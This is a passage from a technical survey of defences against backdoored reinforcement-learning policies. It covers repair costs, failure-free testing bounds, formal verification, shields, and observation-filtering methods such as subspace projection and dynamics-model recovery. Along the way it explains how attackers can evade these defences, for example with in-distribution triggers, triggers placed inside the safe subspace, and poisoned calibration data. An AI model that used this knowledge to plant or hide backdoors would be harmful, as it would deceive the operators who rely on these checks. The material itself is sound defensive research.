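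The alternative to all of these repairs is to discard the supplied policy and train a new one on trusted data, which takes far more computation. In the Plan2Cleanse experiments, BIRD used about 50,000 environment steps to repair a Breakout policy, while Kiourti and colleagues trained their Atari policies on 80 million states, or 1,600 times as many. PolicyCleanse took about two and a half hours on one graphics card to find a first trigger, and close to two more to remove it. PolicyCleanse compares this with the millions of training iterations that a new agent needs. Replanning needs no training, but for the humanoid it simulates 2,000 steps every time it replaces an action, so 25 replacements take about as many steps as BIRD's repair of the Breakout policy. In the phone network, each replacement took 26 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for the controller.

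Repairing a policy usually makes it perform somewhat worse when no trigger is present. BIRD reduced the clean score in Space Invaders from 610 to 529. When Chen and colleagues ran BIRD for the Plan2Cleanse comparison, the clean score fell by 4% in Pong and 13% in shortened games of Breakout. However, their table gives identical scores and spreads for BIRD with and without the trigger, so one set may be a copy of the other. Replanning doesn't lower the score on clean runs as long as no ordinary move falls in a dangerous region. A newly trained policy could be better or worse than the one it replaces, depending on the defender's data, skill and computing budget.

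The main advantage of training a new policy is that it keeps nothing from the supplier's network. Researchers can check a repair with the real trigger because they planted it, but a defender has only the reconstructed one. BIRD also assumes a single backdoor, while some of the attacks that Ma and colleagues studied plant several in one policy. A defender who finds one trigger knows that the supplier, or somebody with access to the supplier's files, is hostile, and has little reason to think that there are no others. Anyone who can train a replacement on trusted data should then do so, and use a repaired policy only until the replacement is ready.

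## Testing and formally verifying a policy against a specification

A company that has repaired a supplied policy, or trained its own, still has to decide whether to use it. Test results show how the policy behaved in the observed runs. A proof can establish that the policy meets a specification in every state in a given set, including states that no test reached. Neither establishes that the policy does what its owner intends, because owners rarely write down everything they want.

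### What failure-free tests establish

Suppose the delivery robot makes $n$ independent trips without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trips without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million trips without a failure. If a failure occurs and the developer changes the policy, the count starts again, because the earlier trips tested a different policy.

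The bound applies only to trips drawn from the same distribution as the tested ones. If the test building has no floor marker, the trigger never occurs during testing. In a customer's building where the marker appears on one trip in a hundred, the robot would wrongly take corridor B on 1% of trips, ten times the bound from 3,000 tests. A trigger that does occur in the test distribution, but only once in a million trips, has a 0.3% chance of appearing in those 3,000 tests.

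### Proving a property of a single decision

Formal verification replaces sampled runs with a calculation that covers a whole set of inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the basic problem as determining whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. In their example, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must never choose to go forward, even if its sensor readings are slightly wrong.

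A very small network is enough to show the method. Suppose the delivery robot has two inputs, each between 0 and 1: $x_1$ is how obstructed corridor A is, and $x_2$ is how bright the floor is. Its policy has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 1 - h_1 + h_2$$

The robot takes A if $y$ is above zero and B otherwise. The owner wants it to take A whenever A is nearly clear, whatever the floor looks like. The input region is therefore $0 \le x_1 \le 0.2$ and $0 \le x_2 \le 1$, and the forbidden outputs are $y \le 0$.

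Interval bound propagation calculates each unit's lowest and highest possible values, one layer at a time. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 1.2, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $x_2 - x_1$ lies between −0.2 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible output combines the highest $h_1$ with the lowest $h_2$, which gives $1 - 1.2 + 0 = -0.2$. This value is forbidden, so the verifier cannot yet prove the property.

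But no actual input produces −0.2. When $h_1$ is 1.2, $h_2$ is 0.8 and the output is 0.6. The calculation treated the two units as independent, so it allowed a combination of values that cannot occur. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the region and repeats the calculation for each part.

| Floor brightness $x_2$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Range of $y$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
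| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.2 | 0 to 1 | −0.2 to 2 | Unknown |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.5 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.1 to 1.5 | Proved |

One split is enough to prove the property for the whole region.

Now suppose the policy has a third unit, $h_3 = \max(0,\, x_2 - 0.9)$, and the output subtracts $20h_3$. If ordinary floors are never brighter than 0.9, this unit is always zero in a clean environment. A marker with brightness 1 lowers the output by 2 and sends the robot down B. When the verifier splits the inputs and reaches the part with floor brightness between 0.98 and 1, it calculates that $y$ is at most −0.58, so every input in that part breaks the rule. It can return any of them as a counterexample, such as $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, where $y = -1$.

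The verifier found the trigger without prior information that one existed. Unlike trigger reconstruction, it didn't need inputs that nearly match the trigger and lower the reward. However, it needed the complete policy, including any program code attached to the network, and the region it checked had to include the trigger. If the owner had checked only floors with brightness up to 0.9, the proof would have succeeded and the backdoor would have remained in the policy.

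### How far these calculations scale

A verifier can also return "unknown" if it runs out of time or memory before the splitting settles the question. Verification is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of nonlinear units. Exact solvers search for a counterexample and, given enough time, can prove that none exists. Methods based on bounds are faster but less precise. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, bound-based tools handled reinforcement-learning policies better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

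It is harder to find every input in a region that leads to a forbidden action. Marzari and colleagues compiled results for small, fully connected networks, including VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. An exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS. The table gives the share of the unsafe region that two faster methods, PREMAP and RF-ProVe, found and how long they took. Everything PREMAP reports is unsafe, while RF-ProVe allows a small error, at most 0.3% in these tests.

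| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 75.1% in 85 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

These methods are useful for mapping a policy's ordinary weaknesses, but they give less assurance against backdoors. An attacker can make the triggered region very small, and it may lie in the 10% to 25% that the method leaves out. Verifiers that estimate the probability of a forbidden action have the same weakness. If the trigger fills a millionth of the input region, a policy that always takes the forbidden action there can still pass, because its estimated failure probability is nearly zero.

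A network's architecture, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. Most verifiers assume that the network has no memory, or follow its memory for only a fixed number of steps. A trigger made of several moves by another agent, like the one Liu and colleagues used in their Atari experiments, may depend on memory that these verifiers do not cover. Transformers are also hard to verify because their attention layers do not fit the piecewise-linear calculations on which many verifiers rely.

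### Proofs over many steps

A safe action now can still lead to a state from which a collision is unavoidable. To rule that out, the verifier has to combine the policy with a model of the environment. Reachability analysis does this in a loop:

1. Start with a set of possible states.
2. Calculate bounds on the actions that the policy could take anywhere in that set.
3. Use the environment model to calculate bounds on the states that could follow.
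4. Check whether any of them are unsafe. If not, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

The calculated set has to contain every state the system could reach, so it usually also contains some the system couldn't. This excess compounds, so if every step made the set 10% wider than necessary, after 50 steps it would be about 117 times as wide as necessary. The verifier would then report possible collisions everywhere, even for a safe policy. Splitting the set tightens the bounds but takes more time. Marzari and colleagues point out that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to say how many steps are practical.

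A barrier certificate avoids following the set step by step. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

$$B(s) \le 0 \text{ at every starting state}, \qquad B(s) > 0 \text{ at every unsafe state},$$
$$B(s) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(s') \le 0 \text{ for every state } s' \text{ that can follow } s$$

The system starts where $B$ is zero or below and can never move to where $B$ is positive, so it stays safe for any number of steps. Suppose the delivery robot is $d$ metres from a wall and starts with $d$ at least 1. On each step it covers at most half of the remaining distance to a line 0.2 metres from the wall. Then $B = 0.2 - d$ is a barrier certificate. $B$ is at most −0.8 at the start and 0.2 at the wall, and it never becomes positive because the robot never crosses the line.

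The hard part is proving that the policy always respects the half-distance limit, because the proof must hold for every observation the robot might receive at each distance. If the verifier assumes that the camera always reports $d$ correctly, the proof doesn't cover a marker that makes the robot speed up. In complicated systems, people often train a neural network to serve as the certificate. They then have to verify that network too, so much of the original difficulty remains.

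He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, give an idea of what is practical for a real robot. Their policy had 26 inputs, mostly distance readings, and they kept its hidden dimension to 26 so that they could verify the policy. The tool POLAR calculated guaranteed bounds on the robot's speed and turning rate when each input could be wrong by up to 0.01. This took 2.5 seconds per state and nearly four minutes per trip, even with ten processor threads.

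They then simulated nine actions from each range over one control step and counted the state as safe if none caused a collision. They note that this tests a sample of single steps and does not prove that whole trips are safe. In simulation, 99.1% of states passed and 1.7% of trips ended in a collision. In 500 trials on a physical robot, 99.2% of states passed, but the collision rate rose to 8.0%. He and colleagues interpret the steady pass rate as evidence that the safety margins held in the real world, but the collisions suggest that the pass rate is a poor guide to the safety of a trip. Even on the physical trips that ended in a collision, 91% of states passed, because one bad state is enough to cause a collision.

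The check would also provide little evidence about the effect of a floor marker. It covers errors of up to 0.01 around states that the robot visited, and a visible marker could easily change the readings by more than that.

### Certificates against changed observations

Randomised smoothing gives a bound on return over a whole run without a mathematical model of the environment. Before each decision, the agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation. If an attacker shifts the observation slightly, the noisy observations before and after the shift have nearly the same distribution, so the agent's behaviour cannot change much on average. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the fact that a shift of size $\varepsilon$ moves the distribution by at most

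$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, the expected return can fall by no more than this fraction of $b$. The fraction is 20% when the shift is half the noise level, 68% when it is twice the noise level and 95% when it is four times as large.

The bound depends on the noise, not on how the policy was trained, so it also holds for a policy with a backdoor. However, it is only useful if the trigger is small. If a 3-by-3 patch turns black pixels white on a scale from 0 to 1, it shifts a single frame by a Euclidean distance of 3. That is 60 times the noise level of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used in Lunar Lander, and at that size the bound guarantees nothing. Enough noise to hide the patch would also hide much of the picture.

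The limit on the attacker also applies to the total change over a whole run, measured as a straight-line distance, so a shift of 0.1 on each of 100 steps counts as 1.0. A marker that stays in view for much of a trip is therefore likely to exceed the limit. To make the calculation manageable, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the first observation, which then affects the rest of the run. Earlier work on smoothing by Kumar and colleagues showed that, for their bound, this is the worst case for a given total change.

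Li and colleagues also describe two earlier methods that work on individual decisions. CARRL calculates interval bounds on the value of each action for all observations near the current one, and takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. CROP averages action values over noisy observations and uses the gap between the two highest averages to calculate how much the observation can change without changing the decision. Li and colleagues contribute a bound for owners who dislike variable returns as well as low ones. They found that training a policy to avoid risk generally raised the certified return until the policy became too cautious.

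### Extracting a policy that is easier to check

Another option is to replace the neural network with something simpler. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to copy a network. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of questions such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", and existing solvers can reason about it efficiently. VIPER works as follows:

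1. Run the network and record the states it visits and its action in each.
2. Train a tree on these examples.
3. Run the tree, which will visit some new states, and record what the network would have done in them.
4. Add these examples to the rest and train a new tree, giving more weight to states where a mistake is costly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state is

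$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

which is the gap between the network's expected return and the return after the worst possible action. If a wrong turn at the fork costs the delivery robot 0.4 but driving down a staircase costs it 10, the examples at the staircase count 25 times as much. The weighting keeps the trees small. For a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967.

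The trees were much quicker to check than a network. Bastani and colleagues took under three seconds per state to calculate how far each of five Pong states could change before the tree chose a different action. For a separately trained network, Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

They also built a simplified version of Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. A 31-node tree and the network it copied both played perfectly in tests of 50 games. By the rule above, 50 perfect games are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. However, the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After the researchers added one node to the tree, the solver proved in under five seconds that the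 tree would never lose. The proof shows that the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen within a fixed number of steps. The same argument applies again from there, so the proof covers games of any length.

The network did not have this fault, although Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. A proof about a tree covers only that tree, so the owner benefits only by using the tree itself. Whether a proof is possible also depends on the property. In a pole-balancing task, the tree and the network both got perfect scores, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of returning to its target position. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to copy a different controller. In a separate task, where the cart moves to the right, the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole would stay up, but only for the first ten time steps and with simplified physics.

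Extraction might remove a backdoor by accident. VIPER learns only from states that the network or the tree visits, so in a clean environment it receives no examples of triggered behaviour. The Pong tree also received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle instead of the screen image, so a patch on the screen could affect it only by causing errors in the program that extracted those numbers. But Bastani and colleagues did not test a backdoored network, and a tree trained without examples of a trigger could still respond badly to it in some other way.

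A large tree is hard to read as a whole, even though a person can follow any one path through it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER's deep trees, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). The owner can't check a tree of that size by reading it and has to rely on the solver.

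### Shields

A shield lets the owner enforce a rule without analysing the policy. It checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that could lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) constructs a shield by combining a rule and a rough model of the environment into a game. On each turn, the environment makes a move that the model allows, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. An algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can guarantee that it never loses, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in those states.

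Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow would add 6 litres if nothing flowed out. A simple alarm at 100 litres would come too late to prevent an overflow.

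A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards. Correction works on a finished policy and needs no access to its weights, so a customer could use it with a policy from an untrusted supplier. If a trigger causes the policy to choose to open the valve at 98 litres, the shield keeps it closed, whatever the trigger looks like and however the attacker planted it. The shield has to stay in place while the policy is in use, because a policy trained with corrections may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

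The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield also needs correct information about the state. An attacker who can alter the water-level reading can mislead both the shield and the policy, so the shield should have its own sensor where possible. Marzari and colleagues note that most demonstrations of shielding have used small tasks with discrete states and actions.

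### Which injected behaviours a property covers

Suppose an attacker has given the delivery robot one of three policies. The first drives into a wall when the marker appears, the second takes corridor B when the marker appears, and the third always takes corridor B. The table shows which policies each check would catch, assuming the verifier reaches an answer and its model of the building is correct.

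| Check | Hits a wall at the marker | Takes B at the marker | Always takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test trips with the true reward | No | No | Yes |
| Proof that the robot never hits a wall, for all floor patterns | Yes | No | No |
| Proof that it takes A when A is clear, for all floor patterns | No, if it enters A first | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that it takes A when A is clear, for ordinary floors only | No | No | Yes |
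| Shield against hitting walls | Yes | No | No |

Taking corridor B is safe, so a safety rule doesn't exclude it. The owner would have to think of writing a rule about which corridor to take. Many owners use reinforcement learning because they cannot write down the right action for every situation, so a complete specification is unlikely.

Choosing the input region is also difficult when the input is a camera image, because a verifier needs a more exact description than "all floor patterns" of which images show a clear corridor A. If the region includes images in which something covers the camera, even an honest policy may fail. If it contains only small changes to recorded images, it may exclude images that show the marker.

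### Safety constraints during training

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost for dangerous behaviour as well as a reward for its task. Training looks for the highest reward among policies whose expected total cost stays below a limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a case in which this limit doesn't protect a policy from a harmful backdoor. The attacker trains the policy and supplies it to a user, aiming for one that respects the cost limit except when the trigger is present.

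The task was to steer a simulated robot to a goal past eight hazard zones and five vases. The trigger was a particular arrangement of the vases, so the attacker could activate it by moving objects, without access to the robot's sensors. The researchers tried three robots, three safe training methods and five attack frequencies, and measured each combination over 100 episodes. They counted an attack as successful if the average cost stayed within the limit of 25 without the trigger and exceeded it with the trigger, and the trigger did not lower the reward. The attack succeeded in 40 of the 45 combinations.

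In one typical case, the trigger raised the backdoored policy's average cost from 22.6 to 45.9 and its average reward from 15.9 to 21.7. An honestly trained policy had almost the same average cost with the vases in random places (26.2) as in the trigger arrangement (26.3), so the arrangement itself did not make the task more dangerous. Both of the honest policy's costs were slightly over the limit, so a user who compared the two policies without the trigger would have preferred the backdoored one.

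Some of the successes are uncertain. Costs varied greatly between episodes, and in three of the 40 cases the triggered average was above 25 by less than one point, well within the sampling error. The experiment also did not cover users who do their own constrained training on data an attacker has poisoned.

Even for those users, the constraint applies only to an average. At the typical case's costs, the trigger could appear in about 10% of episodes before the average exceeded 25. A stricter rule, that the robot must never enter a hazard zone, would rule out the triggered behaviour, but the honestly trained policies break that rule too, so a verifier would reject them all. The user would then need a shield or a different training method to get a policy that passes.

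## Filtering observations before they reach the policy

A shield corrects a policy's actions after the policy has chosen them, but a defender can also clean the observations before the policy receives them. Bharti and colleagues designed a defence of this kind to go with their definition of the backdoor policy. It filters the observations and leaves the suspect policy unchanged. The defender only has to run the policy for a while in a clean environment, such as a closed track for a self-driving car.

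### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

An observation is a list of $D$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, so it is a point in $D$-dimensional space. Ordinary observations don't vary in every direction, because some pixels never change and others change together. The filter keeps the directions in which ordinary observations vary and removes the rest.

1. Run the suspect policy in the clean environment and record $n$ observations. The theory requires them to be independent, so Bharti and colleagues took one from each episode. They found that about twice as many correlated observations also worked.
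2. Calculate the covariance matrix, which shows how much each number varies and which numbers vary together:

$$\Sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j s_j^{\top}$$

3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_D$. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the variance of the clean observations along it. Keep the $d$ directions with the largest eigenvalues. Together they form the safe subspace.
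4. In use, project each new observation onto the safe subspace and give the policy the result:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (u_i^{\top} s)\, u_i$$

These formulas assume that the average observation is zero. If it isn't, the defender subtracts the average first and adds it back at the end.

Suppose an observation has two numbers, and the clean observations are (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). Their variance is 5 along the first axis and zero along the second, so the defender keeps the first axis. Projection then leaves the first number unchanged and sets the second to zero. The table shows how projection affects two triggers of length 2 when the true observation is (1, 0).

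| Trigger | Observation with trigger | After projection | What remains of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | Nothing |
| (1.2, 1.6) | (2.2, 1.6) | (2.2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |

Projection removes the first trigger completely. The second trigger has length 2. Projection removes the part outside the safe subspace, which has length 1.6, but leaves the part inside it, which has length 1.2. These are 0.8 and 0.6 of the trigger's length. They add up to more than 1 because the two parts are perpendicular, which means their squares, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to 1.

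The part of the trigger that gets through the filter may be too small to activate the backdoor, but the policy still receives (2.2, 0) instead of the true observation, (1, 0). If the first number is the delivery robot's distance from a fork, the robot may turn in the wrong place.

Projection also removes real things that never appeared in the clean runs. If no ladder lay across a corridor while the defender was collecting observations, the filter may wipe part of one from the camera image later. The clean runs therefore have to include anything unusual that the robot needs to see.

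### The guarantee and the data it requires

Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how much return the filtered policy can lose while an attacker is using the trigger. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The trigger lies entirely in the directions that the filter removes. It may sometimes be very large, as long as the observations that the policy receives have an average size of at most $B$.
- The policy changes smoothly with its input. If two observations are a distance $x$ apart, the policy's action probabilities differ by at most $Lx$ in total.
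- Clean observations stay within a fixed range in the removed directions, and extreme values are rare overall.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with high probability

$$V^{*} - V^{\text{filtered}} \;\le\; \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

The left side is the gap between the best possible return and the return of the filtered policy with the trigger present. The square root measures how much clean observations vary in the removed directions, which is the information the filter discards. $L$ relates this loss to the resulting change in the policy's actions. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects the number of decisions that matter, and the other reflects how much return a single wrong decision can lose over the rest of the run. More data cannot reduce this first term, but it is zero if clean observations never vary in the removed directions. The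 second term, $\varepsilon$, is the error from estimating the safe subspace from a limited sample.

The trigger adds nothing to the bound. If the defender knew the true safe subspace, projection would give the same result with or without the trigger, so the filtered policy would act identically. The guarantee therefore covers a trigger that the defender has never seen, unlike most guarantees for robust training.

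The bound can easily become too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible return is 10. If $L = 1$ and the clean observations have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the removed directions, the first term alone is $100 \times 0.1 = 10$, so the policy could lose its entire return without violating the bound.

Bharti and colleagues give the number of clean observations needed as

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

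Halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many observations, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many. The full requirement also grows with $d$, $L^2$, $B^2$ and the inverse square of the gap between the smallest eigenvalue the filter keeps and the largest it removes. If that gap is small, the defender needs a lot of data to tell which directions are safe.

An observation in Breakout is a stack of four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an allowed error of 10 out of a maximum return of 100, the formula gives about 28 billion observations before the other factors are included. Bharti and colleagues used roughly 33,000. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is, at least for images.

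### Tests in Boxing and Breakout

In the first experiment, a Boxing agent received 32 numbers from the game's memory instead of the screen. One of these numbers is always zero in ordinary play. The trigger set it to 255, which made the agent walk up to its opponent and take punches without fighting back. The filter needed no more than 24 clean observations to restore the agent's usual score. This is the easiest possible case, because the trigger affects a number that otherwise has no variance. A defender who noticed the unused number could have set it to zero.

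The Breakout trigger was a small white square in the upper left of the picture, which made the agent stop moving. The filter again restored the normal score once the defender had enough clean observations. It worked best when it kept about 20,000 of the 28,224 directions. With fewer, it removed details the agent needed, and with more, it let the trigger through. Bharti and colleagues chose the number by looking for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues.

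A filter that keeps 20,000 directions, 71% of the total, is not very selective. A trigger pointing in a random direction would keep about 84% of its length (the square root of 0.71). Unusually, the white square lay almost entirely in the other 29%, probably because the pixels it covered hardly change in ordinary play.

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested the same filter on an in-distribution trigger. They trained a Breakout agent to misbehave when one particular tile was missing from the wall at the top of the screen. A missing tile looks ordinary because players knock tiles out, but the game's rules make that exact picture practically impossible. The filter removed a white square, as before, but left the gap in the wall, and the agent's score did not recover.

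The doctoral thesis *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) describes the same test in more detail. The filter needed about 21,000 clean observations to neutralise the white square. No sample size helped against the missing tile. Changing the number of directions hardly helped either, though there was a slight improvement above 25,000. A filter that keeps that many directions lets nearly everything through, so the improvement is more likely to come from a clearer image than from removing the trigger.

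This test covers only one trigger in one game, but the filter fails for a general reason. Tiles disappear in ordinary play, so clean observations vary in those pixels and the filter has to keep that variation. A subspace also contains every combination of the directions that span it, including combinations that never occur. If the delivery robot's clean images show yellow boxes in some places and red cones in others, two yellow boxes beside a red cone will probably lie in or near the safe subspace too. An attacker can therefore collect clean observations, calculate roughly the same subspace as the defender and choose a trigger inside it.

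Triggers made of another agent's moves pose a similar problem, because the observation has not been altered, so there is nothing to clean. Plan2Cleanse (Chen and colleagues) accordingly lists projection, in its review of earlier work, as a defence against altered observations only.

Vyas and colleagues also found that the procedure took several days, longer than training the agent, and concluded that it was too slow for practical use. The number of calculations does not fully explain why it was so slow. Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, about 20 trillion for Breakout, but the defender does this only once, before using the policy. Each projection then takes about $D^2$ operations, or 800 million, which a modern graphics card can do in milliseconds. A better implementation might be much faster, but it would still let the missing tile through. Vyas and colleagues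 then looked for signs of a trigger in the activity of the policy's neurons instead.

### Four attacks on a mobile-network controller

*ORAN-DEFEND* applies the filter to learned controllers that network operators buy from outside suppliers. The controller in the experiments receives eight measurements, including data rates, error rates and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps. The filter is very fast because each observation has only 160 numbers. It keeps 20 directions, so each projection takes about 6,400 multiplications.

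The system also raises an alarm when projection changes an observation by an unusual amount. The alarm score is the length of the part that the filter removes:

$$\rho(s) = \lVert s - \hat{s} \rVert$$

The threshold is set so that 99% of clean observations fall below it. About 1% of clean observations will set off false alarms, or 36 an hour for a controller that makes one decision per second. Controllers of this kind can make up to 100 decisions per second, which would mean 3,600 false alarms an hour, too many for an operator to investigate individually.

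The researchers tested four attacks: TrojDRL; Q-Incept, a form of adversarial inception; BadRL, which tampers only with the steps where the choice of action matters most; and SleeperNets, which changes stored rewards. All four taught the controller to degrade the network's service when the trigger appeared in the measurements.

The filter restored 100% of the return lost to each attack and cut the rate of harmful actions by at least 99.5%. The alarm separated triggered observations from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. Recovery stayed at 100% when the clean sample shrank from 2,048 to 8.

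However, the main experiments used only triggers that the filter could remove. The researchers started with a realistic disturbance, such as lower data rates and higher error rates, and projected it onto the removable directions before adding it to the observation. In the two-dimensional example, this would turn the trigger (1.2, 1.6) into (0, 1.6). The filter is then certain to erase the trigger, apart from errors in estimating the subspace. Testing four attacks adds little, because they differ in how they train the backdoor, while the filter acts only on the trigger, which was removable in every case.

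A further experiment used the whole disturbance, without this restriction. The table shows how much of each trigger's length lay outside the safe subspace. The third column gives the approximate share of the trigger's length that gets through the filter, calculated from the second column as for the two-dimensional trigger.

| Attack | Length outside the safe subspace | Length that gets through | Lost return recovered |
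|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

Recovery fell as more of the trigger moved into the safe subspace. The component of the SleeperNets trigger outside the subspace had about two thirds of the trigger's length, but the component inside, which got through, had three quarters, and the defence largely failed. The paper calls the share outside the subspace the "sole predictor" of recovery, but four data points are too few to establish that, and the attacks also differed in other ways. The paper also reports recovery for SleeperNets inconsistently, as 22.1% in two places and 7.5% in another. The general direction of the result still matches the algebra.

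The alarm failed along with the filter. Its AUROC dropped to 0.62 for SleeperNets and to just above 0.5, the level of chance, for Q-Incept and TrojDRL. Triggered observations sometimes looked more ordinary than clean ones, because the disturbance reduced the part of the observation outside the safe subspace. A small neural network given hand-designed features, such as ratios between measurements, distinguished triggered from clean observations perfectly. But it was trained on labelled examples of both, and a defender who has never seen the trigger has no labelled triggered examples.

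Poisoned calibration data can make a good filter useless. When 10% of the observations used to estimate the safe subspace contained the trigger, recovery for BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero. In the two-dimensional example, if one in ten of the supposedly clean observations carried the trigger (0, 2), the variance along the second axis would rise from zero to 0.36. A defender who keeps every direction with noticeable variance would then keep the trigger's direction too, so the filter would not remove the trigger.

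An autoencoder can also filter observations. This neural network compresses each observation and then reconstructs it. Projection is the simplest, linear version of this. A nonlinear autoencoder can learn that certain measurements occur only in certain combinations, which a flat subspace cannot represent. Trained only on clean observations, it recovered 94.7% to 100% of the lost return across the four attacks, including the three that had defeated projection.

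This is the most promising result in the paper, but the task makes it hard to judge. The controller can only maintain the service or degrade it, and maintaining it is always correct, so a controller that ignored its observations and always maintained the service would get a perfect score. The experiments therefore reveal little about whether a filter preserves the information a policy needs, which was the problem in Breakout when the filter kept too few directions. The simplicity of the task may also explain why such a small clean sample was enough. The experiments did not include an attacker who designs a trigger to survive the autoencoder.

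### Replacing suspect observations with predictions

Projection treats each observation separately. *Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the previous observation and action to predict what the agent should see next. If the actual observation is too far from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction instead.

To build the predictor, the defender runs the suspect policy in a clean environment and trains a neural network, called a dynamics model, on the recorded steps. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 steps. During use, the defence works as follows:

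1. Predict the next observation from the previous one and the action that the agent took.
2. Measure the distance between the prediction and the observation that arrives.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, pass the real observation to the policy. Otherwise, pass on the prediction.
4. Use whichever observation the policy received as the starting point for the next prediction.

An accurate prediction is not always enough, because a small error in the observation can cause a large change in the policy's action. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second version of the model with two objectives. It minimises

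$$\lVert s_t - T(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \rVert + \lVert a_t - \pi(T(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})) \rVert$$

where $T$ is the dynamics model and $\pi$ is the suspect policy. The first term is the error in the predicted observation. The second is the difference between the action the policy actually took and the action it would take on the prediction. In practice, training with the second term requires the policy's weights, while the version without it needs only recorded steps.

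They tested both versions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with backdoored policies from two points in training. The attacker showed the trigger on either one step or two consecutive steps out of every 20. The table gives average scores.

| Condition | Policy after 500,000 steps | Policy after 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 1,523 | 2,994 |
| One triggered step, no defence | 1,247 | 998 |
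| One triggered step, model trained on observations only | 1,526 | 2,214 |
| One triggered step, model trained on observations and actions | 1,516 | 3,113 |
| Two triggered steps, no defence | 112 | 64 |
| Two triggered steps, model trained on observations only | 113 | 679 |
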